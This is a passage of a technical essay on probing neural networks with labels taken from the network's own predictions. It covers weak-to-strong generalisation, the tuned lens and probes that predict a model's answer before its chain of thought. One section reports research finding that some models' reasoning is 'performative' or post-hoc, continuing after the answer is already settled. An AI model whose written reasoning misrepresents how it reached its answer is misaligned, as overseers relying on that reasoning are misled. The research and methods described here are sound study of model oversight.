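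Random errors have the same effect. Suppose that the two classes are linearly separable and that each label is wrong with a probability of 20%, independently of everything else. A probe with accuracy *a* matches the correct labels when it is right and the wrong labels when it is wrong, so

agreement = 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.2 + 0.6*a*

Agreement with the noisy labels rises with accuracy, so the boundary that matches those labels most often is the one that separates the true classes. That boundary is 100% accurate and matches 80% of the noisy labels.

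A real probe may fall short of this. With few examples per dimension, it can fit every wrong label in its training set, so the errors average out only with more data. For some arrangements of the activations, minimising cross-entropy can also give a worse boundary.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of error with linear probes on a language model's activations for science exam questions. One probe, the labeller, used only the first few values of each activation and trained on 10,000 questions with true labels. It then labelled 13,000 other questions, and a second probe, the learner, trained on those labels using all the values. The learner could match the labeller exactly by giving the extra values zero weight.

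The learner was hardly more accurate than the labeller. It agreed with the labeller far more often than the labeller was right, so it must have copied many of the labeller's errors. Burns and colleagues then trained the learner on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the labeller's error rate. The learner was much more accurate than these labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the answers of a labeller that used 300 values. The learner was nearly as accurate as the labeller had been before the flips, so it had averaged out the random errors and kept the labeller's linear ones.

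They also compared several ways of placing the same number of errors, such as at random or on the longest prompts. The resulting models varied widely in accuracy, and the models learned the errors on long prompts especially fast. A network's error rate therefore doesn't determine how accurate a probe trained on its predictions will be.

### Why the last layer is different

A classifier's final layer is itself a linear classifier, so a linear probe on the last activation can reproduce all of the network's predictions, including the errors. With enough examples and a weak enough penalty on the weights, a prediction probe's agreement with the network approaches 100%, and its accuracy approaches the network's accuracy, *A*.

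This is true even if the activations separate the true classes perfectly. For the network that relied too heavily on whether a photograph was taken indoors, a probe trained on its predictions would learn the same rule and also score 50% on balanced data.

When a probe is trained on an earlier layer, the layers after it can apply nonlinear functions to the probed activations. If the network's predictions form an XOR pattern in those activations, a linear probe can't match all of them, however much data it is trained on, so its accuracy can stay above or below the network's.

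The rule about the last layer has two exceptions in language models. One is sampling, in which the model draws its answer at random according to its output probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 80% on every two-option question. Its most likely answer is always right, but its sampled answers are right only 80% of the time. A probe trained on the sampled answers could approach 100% accuracy, because the sampling errors are random and the probe can't predict them from the activation. Comparing the probe with the model's most likely answers removes this advantage.

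The other exception occurs when the model writes out its reasoning after the probed position. At that position, the final layer computes only the next word, which may be the first word of the reasoning. The eventual answer depends on many later activations and on any words sampled before it, so a probe on the earlier activation is not guaranteed to match that answer, even at the last layer.

Knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output, gives similar results. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so that an exact copy was possible. The teacher, a small digit classifier trained on only 200 images, was 84–86% accurate. A student trained to match it on the full set of 60,000 digit images and many more from a related dataset reached over 99% agreement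 with the teacher but was no more accurate.

Stanton and colleagues then tried a larger network, ResNet-56, on photographs in 100 classes. Agreement between student and teacher stayed far below 99%. With a small training set, the student was more accurate than the teacher, which they point out is possible only if the two disagree on some images. Adding synthetic images raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy.

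Low agreement doesn't imply high accuracy, however. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student language model's agreement with its teacher and its performance. Agreement falls whether the student departs from the teacher's correct answers or from its errors.

### Networks that memorised wrong labels

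Burns and colleagues used a probe to produce the labels, and distillation trains the student's own layers. A closer test would train a probe on a network's own activations, with the network's answers as labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) came close to this in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*.

Ketha and Ramaswamy trained image classifiers on data in which they had replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with randomly chosen classes. Slightly fewer labels were wrong, because a random choice sometimes lands on the true class. They trained each network until it fitted at least 99% of these labels, or for at most 500 passes through the data. A network that reached 99% predicted the corrupted label for almost every training image. A probe fitted to the corrupted labels on those images is therefore almost the same as a prediction probe, although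 they did not use the network's outputs as labels.

They compared two linear probes, ordinary logistic regression trained with cross-entropy and a method they call VeLPIC. For each class, VeLPIC finds the direction along which that class's activations extend furthest from the origin. It then assigns a new activation to the class whose direction matches it best.

As the networks memorised the wrong labels, their accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell. VeLPIC's accuracy often fell much less, leaving it more accurate than the network. The accuracy of logistic regression usually fell along with the network's at one or more layers. Late in training, at high levels of label corruption, VeLPIC was almost always more accurate than logistic regression.

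Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that logistic regression does worse because fitting the wrong labels lowers its loss. VeLPIC only summarises the images in each labelled class with a direction. With ten equally common classes and 40% of the labels replaced at random, 64% of the images labelled "cat" are still cats, and each other class makes up about 4%, so the direction for that label will mostly reflect cats. Both probes are linear and use the same labels, so whether a probe beats the network can depend on how the researcher fits it.

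In another experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the weights of the network's final layer with VeLPIC's class directions. In most cases this immediately made the network more accurate on test images. For most of the edited networks they examined, predictions on the training images matched the partly corrupted labels about as often as those labels were correct, which suggests that the networks had stopped repeating the memorised errors.

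ResNet-18, the most modern network in the study, was an exception. None of the probes on its later layers was more accurate than the network, and replacing the final weights often made the network less accurate, especially when few labels were wrong. A nonlinear probe on its early layers was more accurate than the network. Some of that probe's accuracy was there before training, since when many labels were wrong, it was more accurate on the untrained ResNet-18 than the trained network ever was.

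### When imitation provably reduces error

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives conditions under which a probe trained to imitate a network cannot have a larger error than the network. The theorem applies to numerical scores, not classes. Let *g* be the true score for an input, *f* the network's score and *q* the probe's score. The researcher picks the probe that minimises the misfit, which is the average squared difference between *q* and *f*.

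The theorem requires the set of possible probes to be convex, which means that any weighted average of two probes in the set is also in the set. Linear functions satisfy this. The true score *g* must also be in the set. Then, writing E for the average over all inputs,

E[(*q* − *g*)²] ≤ E[(*f* − *g*)²] − E[(*q* − *f*)²]

The probe's error is at most the network's error minus the misfit.

To prove this, move the probe a small fraction *t* of the way towards the truth, to *q* + *t*(*g* − *q*). Because the set is convex, this is also a possible probe, so it cannot be closer to *f* than *q* is. Its average squared distance from *f* is

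E[(*q* − *f*)²] + 2*t* E[(*g* − *q*)(*q* − *f*)] + *t*² E[(*g* − *q*)²]

The last two terms together must therefore be at least zero. Dividing them by *t* and letting *t* shrink to zero shows that E[(*g* − *q*)(*q* − *f*)] ≥ 0. Now write *g* − *f* as (*g* − *q*) + (*q* − *f*) and square it:

E[(*f* − *g*)²] = E[(*q* − *g*)²] + E[(*q* − *f*)²] + 2E[(*g* − *q*)(*q* − *f*)]

The final term cannot be negative, so the network's error is at least the probe's error plus the misfit.

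For example, suppose an activation *h* is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and the true score equals *h*. The network is right except at 0, where its score is 3 too high. The best straight line through its scores is *q* = *h* + 1.

| Activation | True score | Network's score | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The network's average squared error is 3, the misfit is 2 and the probe's error is 1. A straight line cannot fit the bump in the middle, but it reproduces the average upward shift. For an unrestricted linear probe, the final term must be zero because the probe could also move away from the truth, so the gain equals the misfit exactly. This is consistent with experiments by Charikar and colleagues on artificial data, in which linear fits improved on the labeller by almost exactly the misfit.

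Most probing experiments don't meet the conditions. If the true score is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the conditions require a linear function that equals 1 on every cat and −1 on every dog. This is much stricter than linear separability. In the earlier example, where cats lie between 1 and 3, the classes are separable, but any linear function that separates them has different values for different cats.

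Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of this result for finite samples and for a true score that lies slightly outside the set. It adds error terms that shrink as the sample grows and the probe's best fit to the truth improves. These terms can be large in practice. In one experiment, models were trained to predict the solubility of molecules using the predictions of eight weaker models as labels. For four of the eight, the misfit was larger than the weaker model's error, so without the added terms the result would require a negative error, which is impossible.

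When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles and gave the labeller the better representation of the data, the trained model's misfit to the labels made it less accurate than the labeller instead of more accurate. The labels were nearly correct, so almost every disagreement with them was a mistake. A probe on an early layer of an accurate network may be less accurate than the network for the same reason.

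Lower squared error also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose there are three kinds of cat photograph and three kinds of dog photograph, all equally common. Each activation has two values, and the first is the true score. The network calls an animal a cat if its score is positive.

| | Activation | True score | Network's score | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
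| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cat | (1, 1) | 1 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Dog | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Dog | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Dog | (−1, −1) | −1 | −10 | −8.5 |

The network classifies every photograph correctly. The best linear fit to its scores is 4 times the first value plus 4.5 times the second. This fit misclassifies one kind of cat and one kind of dog. The average squared error falls from 27 to 22.5, as the theorem requires, but accuracy falls from 100% to 67%.

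Later papers extended the theorem to other losses. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) proved a similar result for a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, again for convex sets. The probabilities that softmax probes can produce don't form a convex set, because averaging the probabilities from two probes generally gives probabilities that no single probe can produce. For sets that aren't convex, they use weighted averages of several models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a more general formula with a cross term that can't be positive when the set is convex. These results are about loss, so they don't rule out a fall in accuracy like the one in the table.

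### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The theorem grew out of the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, who wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In place of a human supervisor, they used a small language model trained on true labels, then trained a larger model on the small model's answers. They call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the larger model does better than the small one.

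"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" compared a larger model's accuracy when trained on a smaller model's labels with its accuracy when trained on true labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between the smaller model's accuracy and GPT-4's accuracy when trained on true labels. A modified loss that rewarded GPT-4 for being confident, even when it disagreed with its labels, raised this to nearly 80%.

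One of their smaller experiments trained linear probes on labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs, and the probes learned to predict those labels from the activations of two newer networks called DINO, which had been trained on images without class labels.

| DINO network | Probe trained on AlexNet's answers | Probe trained on true labels |
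|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% |

Both probes were more accurate on 10,000 other photographs than the network that had labelled their training data, but they read the activations of a different, better network. The result shows that imitating a classifier can produce a more accurate one. It doesn't show how often a probe is more accurate than the network whose own activations it reads.

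Weak supervision worked poorly on some tasks. For predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the larger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing when the labels came from the smallest models. When the labeller was much weaker than the learner, the learner often became more accurate at first, but then began to copy the labeller's errors and lost accuracy before it had seen all the training data once.

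Burns and colleagues expected that a learner with unlimited training data would imitate its labeller perfectly, and so be no more accurate than it. This follows if the learner can represent the labeller exactly. A linear probe on the last layer can do so, but one on an earlier layer may not be able to.

More recently, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed when a nonlinear image network can become more accurate than the linear network it learns from. When data are plentiful, the learner corrects some of the wrong labels early on, but training for too long can undo the improvement. When data are scarce, the learner overfits, and the amount of data determines whether this harms its performance on new examples.

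*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose first layer has random weights. For certain targets, the learner's error scales as the square of the labeller's, so when the labeller's error falls by a factor of 10, the learner's falls by a factor of 100. With other targets or stopping times, the learner improves on the labeller by less, or not at all.

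In both studies the learner is a stronger model than its labeller, whereas a probe on the last layer has the same form as the layer it imitates. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines linear regression in which the learner and labeller have the same form. The learner gets *m* new examples, fewer than the *d* values in each activation, and chooses the smallest weights that fit them. It can only use directions that those examples span, so it cannot copy the labeller exactly.

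A simple calculation shows that this isn't enough to make it more accurate. Suppose that the *d* values are independent and vary equally. Let *F* be the labeller's average squared error and *S* the average square of the true score. On average, the learner keeps a fraction *m*/*d* of the labeller's error and loses the remaining fraction, 1 − *m*/*d*, of the true signal:

learner's error = (*m*/*d*)*F* + (1 − *m*/*d*)*S*

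This is lower than *F* only if *S* is lower than *F*, and in that case scoring every input zero would already beat the labeller. The learner can improve on a useful labeller if the true signal lies mainly along directions in which the activations vary widely and the labeller's errors lie along other directions. With a small sample, the learner then retains more of the signal than of the errors.

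## What does a probe that matches the network's predictions show about the network?

When a prediction probe agrees with the network on nearly all held-out examples, a linear function of the activations at that layer is enough to predict the network's answer. The network may still compute its answer from features the probe ignores. A prediction probe can be more accurate than the network, so the network's accuracy is not an upper limit on the probe's. The evidence therefore comes from their agreement, and its strength depends on what else could have produced that agreement.

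### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, is a set of prediction probes for a language model, one for each layer. It builds on the logit lens, published in 2020 by a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises this vector, which gives it a standard size, and multiplies it by an output matrix *U* with one row for each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. If *h* is the residual stream after some layer and *R* is the sum of everything that later layers add, then

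model's scores = *U* norm(*h* + *R*)

The logit lens simply leaves out *R*:

logit lens = *U* norm(*h*)

It works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In more than half the layers of OPT 125M and BLOOM, its top prediction is often the current input token. This may be partly because later layers add a vector that is far from zero on average, so skipping them gives *U* an unusual input. Different layers can also represent the same feature along different directions, and *U* fits only those used in the final layer.

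The tuned lens corrects for both:

tuned lens = *U* norm(*Ah* + *b*)

The vector *b* makes up for the average of what the later layers would have added, and the matrix *A* maps this layer's directions to those of the last layer. Training adjusts only *A* and *b*, which are separate for each layer. The normalisation makes the lens slightly nonlinear, but it mainly rescales all the scores together.

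The label is the model's full output, a probability *p*(*v*) for every token *v*. If the lens gives that token the probability *q*(*v*), the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) log₂(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*))

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that the model gives "dog" 0.8 and "cat" 0.2, and the lens gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both choose "dog", so they agree on the top answer, but the divergence is still about 0.13 bits.

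Keeping the model's *U* also makes the probe much smaller. If an activation has 5,000 values and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, *A* has 25 million weights, while a new output matrix would have 250 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new output matrices needed much more training and often gave worse predictions.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tests the lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. In every model family, the tuned lens predicted the true label, the actual next token, better than the logit lens did. The paper also compares each lens's average probabilities over a large body of text with the model's own, and the tuned lens was much closer to the model. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers because it favoured some tokens throughout the text. By the same measure, the outputs of the Pythia models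 with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

### Do the lens and the model use the same directions?

A lens could match the model's output by reading features that the later layers ignore. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran two causal tests, changing the activations and comparing the effects on the lens and on the model.

The first test asks whether directions that matter to the lens also matter to the model. To erase a direction *v* of length 1, they replaced the activation's value along it with the average value:

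*h*′ = *h* + (*v* · (*m* − *h*))*v*

where *m* is the mean activation. This is gentler than setting the value to zero, which can give the later layers an input they never normally receive. They searched for the direction whose erasure changed the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Finally, they erased each direction in the model itself and measured how much the model's output changed.

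At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two rankings of influence had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. Every direction that was influential in the lens also mattered to the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since erasing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. The lens clearly passed this test, but part of the correlation may come from the activations themselves, because erasing a direction along which they vary widely changes the activation a lot, and that is likely to affect almost any later computation.

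The second test measures whether the directions affect the lens's predictions and the model's in the same way. At each layer of Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the lens's ten most influential directions and replaced the activation's values along them with values from another, randomly chosen text. If this edit makes "dog" more likely in the lens's prediction, it should also make "dog" more likely in the model's output. They compared the changes in the two sets of log-probabilities, giving more weight to tokens to which the model assigned higher probability. The score is 1 if the changes have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated.

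The changes were more similar at later layers, as expected, because less computation remains there. The tuned lens scored "somewhat higher" than the logit lens at every layer. This result is weaker than the first because it shows that the tuned lens improves on a method with known faults, not that it closely matches the model.

Barez and colleagues object that the lens is correlational, because a probe can decode information that plays no causal role. The two tests partly answer this objection for the models that Belrose and colleagues examined, but other prediction probes need their own tests.

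### Prediction depth

Probes at every layer also show how early each individual answer becomes readable. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) calls this the prediction depth and measures it in image classifiers. It uses nonlinear probes, each of which gives an image the most common class among the 30 training images with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the first layer at which the probe gives the network's final answer and all later probes do too. Layer 0 is the image itself, so an image has depth 0 if comparing pixels gives the network's answer and every later probe agrees.

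The networks were more often right on images with a low prediction depth. To see how stable the predictions were, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks with different random seeds, each on a random 90% of the data. Most of the networks predicted the same class for an image with a low depth, even when that class was wrong. At high depths, the prediction often depended on the seed and the training images. An error that probes can read from early layers therefore probably comes from what the image looks like and is shared by other networks.

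Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens to measure prediction depth in Pythia 12B and compared it with the training step after which the model's answer to a question stopped changing. The two were positively correlated on all 11 tasks for which they report results, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66, so answers that stopped changing later in training also tended to become readable at later layers.

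### Predicting an answer before the model writes it

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so the eventual answer is harder for a probe to predict than the next token. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes to predict the answer that Llama 3.1 8B would eventually give. The probes read the 18th of its 32 layers at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On each of eight multiple-choice datasets, the probes' predictions matched the model's answers more often than chance, but the rate varied widely. It was 88% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

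Ashok and May then used the probes to save computation. If a probe's confidence passed a threshold, its prediction became the answer and the model generated no text. They set the threshold on separate questions, so that predictions above it matched the model's answers at least 90% of the time. Across 27 datasets, this reduced the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average. Accuracy fell by 1.34 points in the worst case and rose by 0.46 points on average. The model was more likely to be wrong on questions where the probe failed to predict the model's answer, so replacing those answers did little to reduce accuracy.

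The same kind of probe was close to random at predicting whether the model's answer would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that predicting errors requires knowledge the model lacks. But the probe could also have failed because of the XOR arrangement, in which a linear probe can't separate correct answers from wrong ones.

Whether a probe can predict a model's answer before the reasoning starts depends on how much the model needs the reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models on four yes/no tasks, using 500 questions per task to fit the probe and 500 to test it. Their probe is the difference between the model's average activations before a "yes" and before a "no", taken at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The table gives the model's accuracy and the probe's AUC for predicting the model's answer.

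| Task | Gemma 2 9B, accuracy without reasoning | Gemma 2 9B, accuracy with reasoning | Gemma 2 9B, probe's AUC | Probe's AUC, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 |
| Judging sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 0.688–0.878 |

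The probe was nearly perfect on the two tasks where reasoning did not help Gemma 2 9B. It was worst on logical deduction, where reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 24 points. One would expect this pattern if the model works out its logical deduction answers while it writes.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to predict models' final answers during their reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two models trained to reason at length, on four-option multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, a linear probe matched DeepSeek-R1's final answer only 31.85% of the time, where chance is about 28%. An attention probe, which combines the activations of the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each, matched it 87.98% of the time.

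The linear probe's failure is consistent with the results of Ashok and May and of Cox and colleagues, who read the activation at one fixed position, the end of the prompt. Boppana and colleagues used a single linear probe at every position in a long text, and most tokens' activations probably don't carry the answer. The attention probe can use activations from earlier tokens that do. Its 87.98% is an average over all positions, including late ones where the model may already have written its answer in the reasoning.

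How early the attention probe could predict the model's final answer depended on the benchmark. On MMLU, the probe predicted it well from the start of the reasoning, while a second language model that read only the text written so far could not predict it until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on MMLU "performative" because it continues after the probe can already predict the answer.

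They also cut off the reasoning at different points and made the model answer immediately. On MMLU, this recovered the final answer early too. This is stronger evidence than the probe because it uses the model's own readout instead of a trained classifier. It still doesn't prove that the model had chosen its answer before the interruption, since the instruction to answer gives the model a little more computation to choose one.

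### Predictable answers can still change

A probe can predict the answer a model will give after its own reasoning, even if different reasoning could change that answer. Cox and colleagues tested this by editing the reasoning on questions that the models had answered correctly. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead inserted reasoning that led to the wrong answer, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model, although the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly.

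Cox and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction influenced the answer. To push the model towards the wrong answer, they added a multiple of the direction to the activation at every token the model generated. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe's. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random directions in every combination, usually by a large margin. In one example, a push towards "plausible" made the model write that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and then give the wrong answer.

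This is good evidence that the direction can affect the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model had chosen an answer before it started to reason, because the push continued until the model wrote its final answer and may have directly influenced that last word. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this. They also had little success changing the answers of a model trained to reason at length.

### Input features that correlate with the answer

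A prediction probe can agree with the network without reading anything the network uses. Suppose a network distinguishes cats from dogs by the shape of their ears. At an early layer, a linear probe cannot read ear shape, but it can read whether the photograph was taken indoors. If 95% of the animals the network labels "cat" are indoors and 95% of those it labels "dog" are outdoors, a probe that reads only the setting will agree with the network 95% of the time. Photographing the same cat outdoors would change the probe's answer but not the network's.

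The remedy is an input baseline, in which the researcher trains the same probe on the raw input, again with the network's predictions as labels, and compares the agreement. If agreement is 90% on the pixels and 95% at the layer, the network's computation up to that layer has made its answer only slightly easier for the probe to predict. The probe has to be equally limited in both cases, since an unlimited one could predict the network's answer perfectly from the pixels. A baseline from an untrained network is also useful.

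Prediction depth partly includes this baseline, because layer 0 is the image. If an image has depth 0, a probe on the image itself already matches the network's prediction, so high agreement at a later layer is no evidence that the network's processing contributed to the match.

For language models, the corresponding baseline is a classifier that sees only the text. Boppana and colleagues found that their attention probes predicted the final answer better than chance even while the model was still reading the question. This could mean the model forms an early preference, or that the model's answer can be partly predicted from the question's wording alone. A classifier trained on the same words would help separate these explanations.

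To control for learning, they trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%, about the same as chance. They infer from this that the real probe reads out existing information and does no computation of its own. But this control has the same weakness as Wilam's shuffled labels, since any probe can only guess random labels on new questions. The transfer results are more helpful. Probes trained only on MMLU agreed with DeepSeek-R1 on 67.8% of GPQA-Diamond, averaged over all positions, so they did not rely entirely on regularities of the MMLU questions.

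In one of Ashok and May's tests, probes on the first quarter of a question were close to random, and agreement with the network's predictions jumped at the last few tokens of the prompt. So a few telling words at the start of the question cannot explain the result, but the question as a whole still might, because only the later tokens come after the whole question.

### Intermediate concepts

A network may also compute intermediate results that are not themselves answers. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published research on its Claude models that describes an internal representation of "France". The model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent, giving a different output for each question.

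A prediction probe can miss such a step even when it agrees perfectly with the network. Suppose a model answers questions about capitals by identifying the country at one layer and looking up the capital at the next. For a question about France, the activation at the first of these layers encodes France but not Paris. A probe trained there on the model's answers learns to map the direction for France to the label "Paris" and the direction for Japan to "Tokyo". It then perfectly predicts the answers to new questions about the same countries. The probe has learned the lookup from its labels, so the answer is linearly readable at that layer, in the sense that a linear probe can predict it, before the network has looked it up.

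The probes of Cox and colleagues seem to work similarly. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the directions they had found, the top tokens expressed general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task, rather than answer labels. They conclude that the probes detect these concepts, which determine the answer in the context of the question.

The tuned lens is especially likely to skip intermediate steps because it is trained to predict the model's final output. If the model eventually outputs "Paris", a lens that shows "France" at a middle layer gets a higher loss than one that already shows "Paris". Barez and colleagues warn that the learned maps can therefore hide intermediate computation. They cite work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) in which the tuned lens skipped more of this computation than the logit lens did.

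*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a contrary result, tracing how a model predicts "worst" after reading "best of times". The tuned lens decodes a unit in layer 5 as "opposite", an intermediate concept rather than the answer. The logit lens shows the steps from "best" to "worst" only at layers 9 to 11, about six layers later than the tuned lens does.

The two findings are compatible because this analysis applied the lens to the contributions of single units. The training loss brings the prediction based on the whole residual stream closer to the final output, but the same translation into the model's vocabulary can still show what one unit adds. With either the whole stream or a single unit, a concept would remain hard to recognise if the vocabulary had no suitable token for it.

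### Knowledge that does not reach the output

A prediction probe's labels come from the network's answers, so they also leave out any knowledge those answers don't show. In the Volvo B58 example, a prediction probe trained on Gemma 2 9B's usual answer would learn to output "BMW". If a probe trained on true labels finds hidden knowledge, a prediction probe's failure to find it is not evidence that the knowledge is absent.

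However, information can reach the output on some inputs and not on others. Belrose and colleagues gave three models several example questions, all with wrong answers, followed by a new question. The models' final answers were no better than guessing. But the tuned lens at an early layer was 40–45% accurate on a task with three possible answers, so the later layers had apparently overridden a better prediction. The researchers had trained the lens to match the final output on ordinary text, so it could not have learned the correct answers from these misleading prompts.

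*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar effect for sequences generated by a random process whose correct next-token probabilities are known. At early to middle layers, the tuned lens was closer to the correct probabilities than the model's final output was. The lens was trained only on the model's output, so according to the paper it cannot contain information about the correct probabilities that the model has not computed. Its closer match must then come from a better prediction inside the model that later layers make worse.

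That conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the training signal alone. If the researchers fitted the lens to the model's outputs on the same kind of sequence, the lens could have smoothed out some of the model's errors, as other restricted probes do, and come closer to the correct probabilities than the model did. This explanation is less likely for the experiment with wrong examples, because the lens was trained on other text.

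### Agreement on the network's errors

Despite these limits, a prediction probe's results on the examples the network gets wrong can provide evidence that a true-label probe cannot. A true-label probe's training labels contain no information about which mistakes the network makes. If the probe were perfectly accurate, it would agree with a 90% accurate network on 90% of examples and on none of the errors. A prediction probe with 90% agreement might also match the network only on the examples that the network classifies correctly.

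Higher agreement rules this out. Let *A* be the network's accuracy and *G* the probe's agreement with it. Even if the probe repeats all of the network's correct answers, these contribute only *A* to the agreement, so the rest has to come from repeated errors. The share of the network's errors that the probe repeats is therefore at least

(*G* − *A*)/(1 − *A*)

With *A* = 90% and *G* = 94%, the probe must repeat at least 40% of the network's errors, which it could not do by predicting the true class.

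Cox and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B was 77.2% accurate on the anachronism task and that the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.997. If the probe's score depended only on the true answer, its AUC would be the average of the share of the model's "yes" answers that were correct and the share of its "no" answers that were correct. For that average to be 0.997, both shares, and therefore the model's accuracy, would have to be at least 99.4%. The probe must therefore have predicted many of the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, unless most of the model's mistakes were responses that the researchers could not parse.

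This shows that the activations before the reasoning contain information about this model's answers, not just about the correct ones. It doesn't show where that information comes from. Baldock and colleagues found that most networks make the same mistake on some images, and a probe may predict such a mistake by detecting that a cat looks like a dog. The input baseline should therefore be reported separately for the network's errors. If a probe on the raw input repeats 10% of them and a probe on a middle layer repeats 60%, most of the errors the second probe repeats became linearly readable in the layers in between.

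## How can an experiment separate the true label from the network's answer?

To find out whether a probe follows the true label or the network's answer, a researcher has to test it on examples where the two differ. An accurate network produces few such examples, so the researcher needs either a very large test set or a network designed to give wrong answers.

### The size of the disagreement set

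Suppose a two-class network is 95% accurate on a test set of 2,000 images. Its answer matches the true label on 1,900 images and differs on the other 100. Probes A and B each give the shared label on 1,880 of the 1,900. On the 100 images where the network's answer is wrong, probe A gives the true label 60 times and probe B gives it 40 times.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 2,000 images | 97% | 96% |
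| Agreement on all 2,000 images | 96% | 97% |
| True label given on the disagreement set | 60% | 40% |

The probes have almost the same scores over the whole test set. The last row shows the difference between them because it leaves out the 1,900 images where the true label and the network's answer match. Researchers should therefore report results on the disagreement set as well as the overall scores.

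The last row is also based on only 100 images, which is very little evidence. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of a score, so probe A's score is 60% ± 9.6 points, or about 50% to 70%. The probe might give the true label and the network's answer almost equally often, or it might give the true label more than twice as often. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points takes about 370 images that the network misclassifies. Getting that many takes about 7,400 test images for a network with 95% accuracy, and about 37,000 for one with 99%.

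*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a quick check of whether an experiment is feasible. The number of examples needed to expect at least 25 disagreements is 25 divided by the share of examples on which the labels differ. That is 500 examples if they differ on 5%, and 2,500 if they differ on 1%. With 25 disagreements the interval is about ±19 points, so passing this check doesn't make the experiment precise.

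With ten classes, a probe can also give a class that matches neither the true label nor the network's answer. The two shares then no longer add up to 100%, so the share that matches the network's answer needs its own row. A probe that guessed at random would give each label about 10% of the time, so giving the true label on 30% of the network's errors could be a real finding.

The disagreement set has a larger share of mislabelled images, and of images that are hard for the network to classify, than a random sample would. Suppose 1% of the dataset's labels are wrong and the network gives the correct class for those images. Then 20 of the 100 disagreements are labelling errors. A researcher should check all 100 images by hand, which is practical for a set this small.

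The true label and the network's answer must also differ on some of the examples used to train the probes, so the researcher should fit both probes on images outside the network's own training set, where the network makes more errors. A dataset like that of Sun and colleagues, in which half of the model's answers are wrong, provides more of these examples, but the overall scores then apply to that mixture and not to the data the model normally receives.

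### Conflicts that arise naturally

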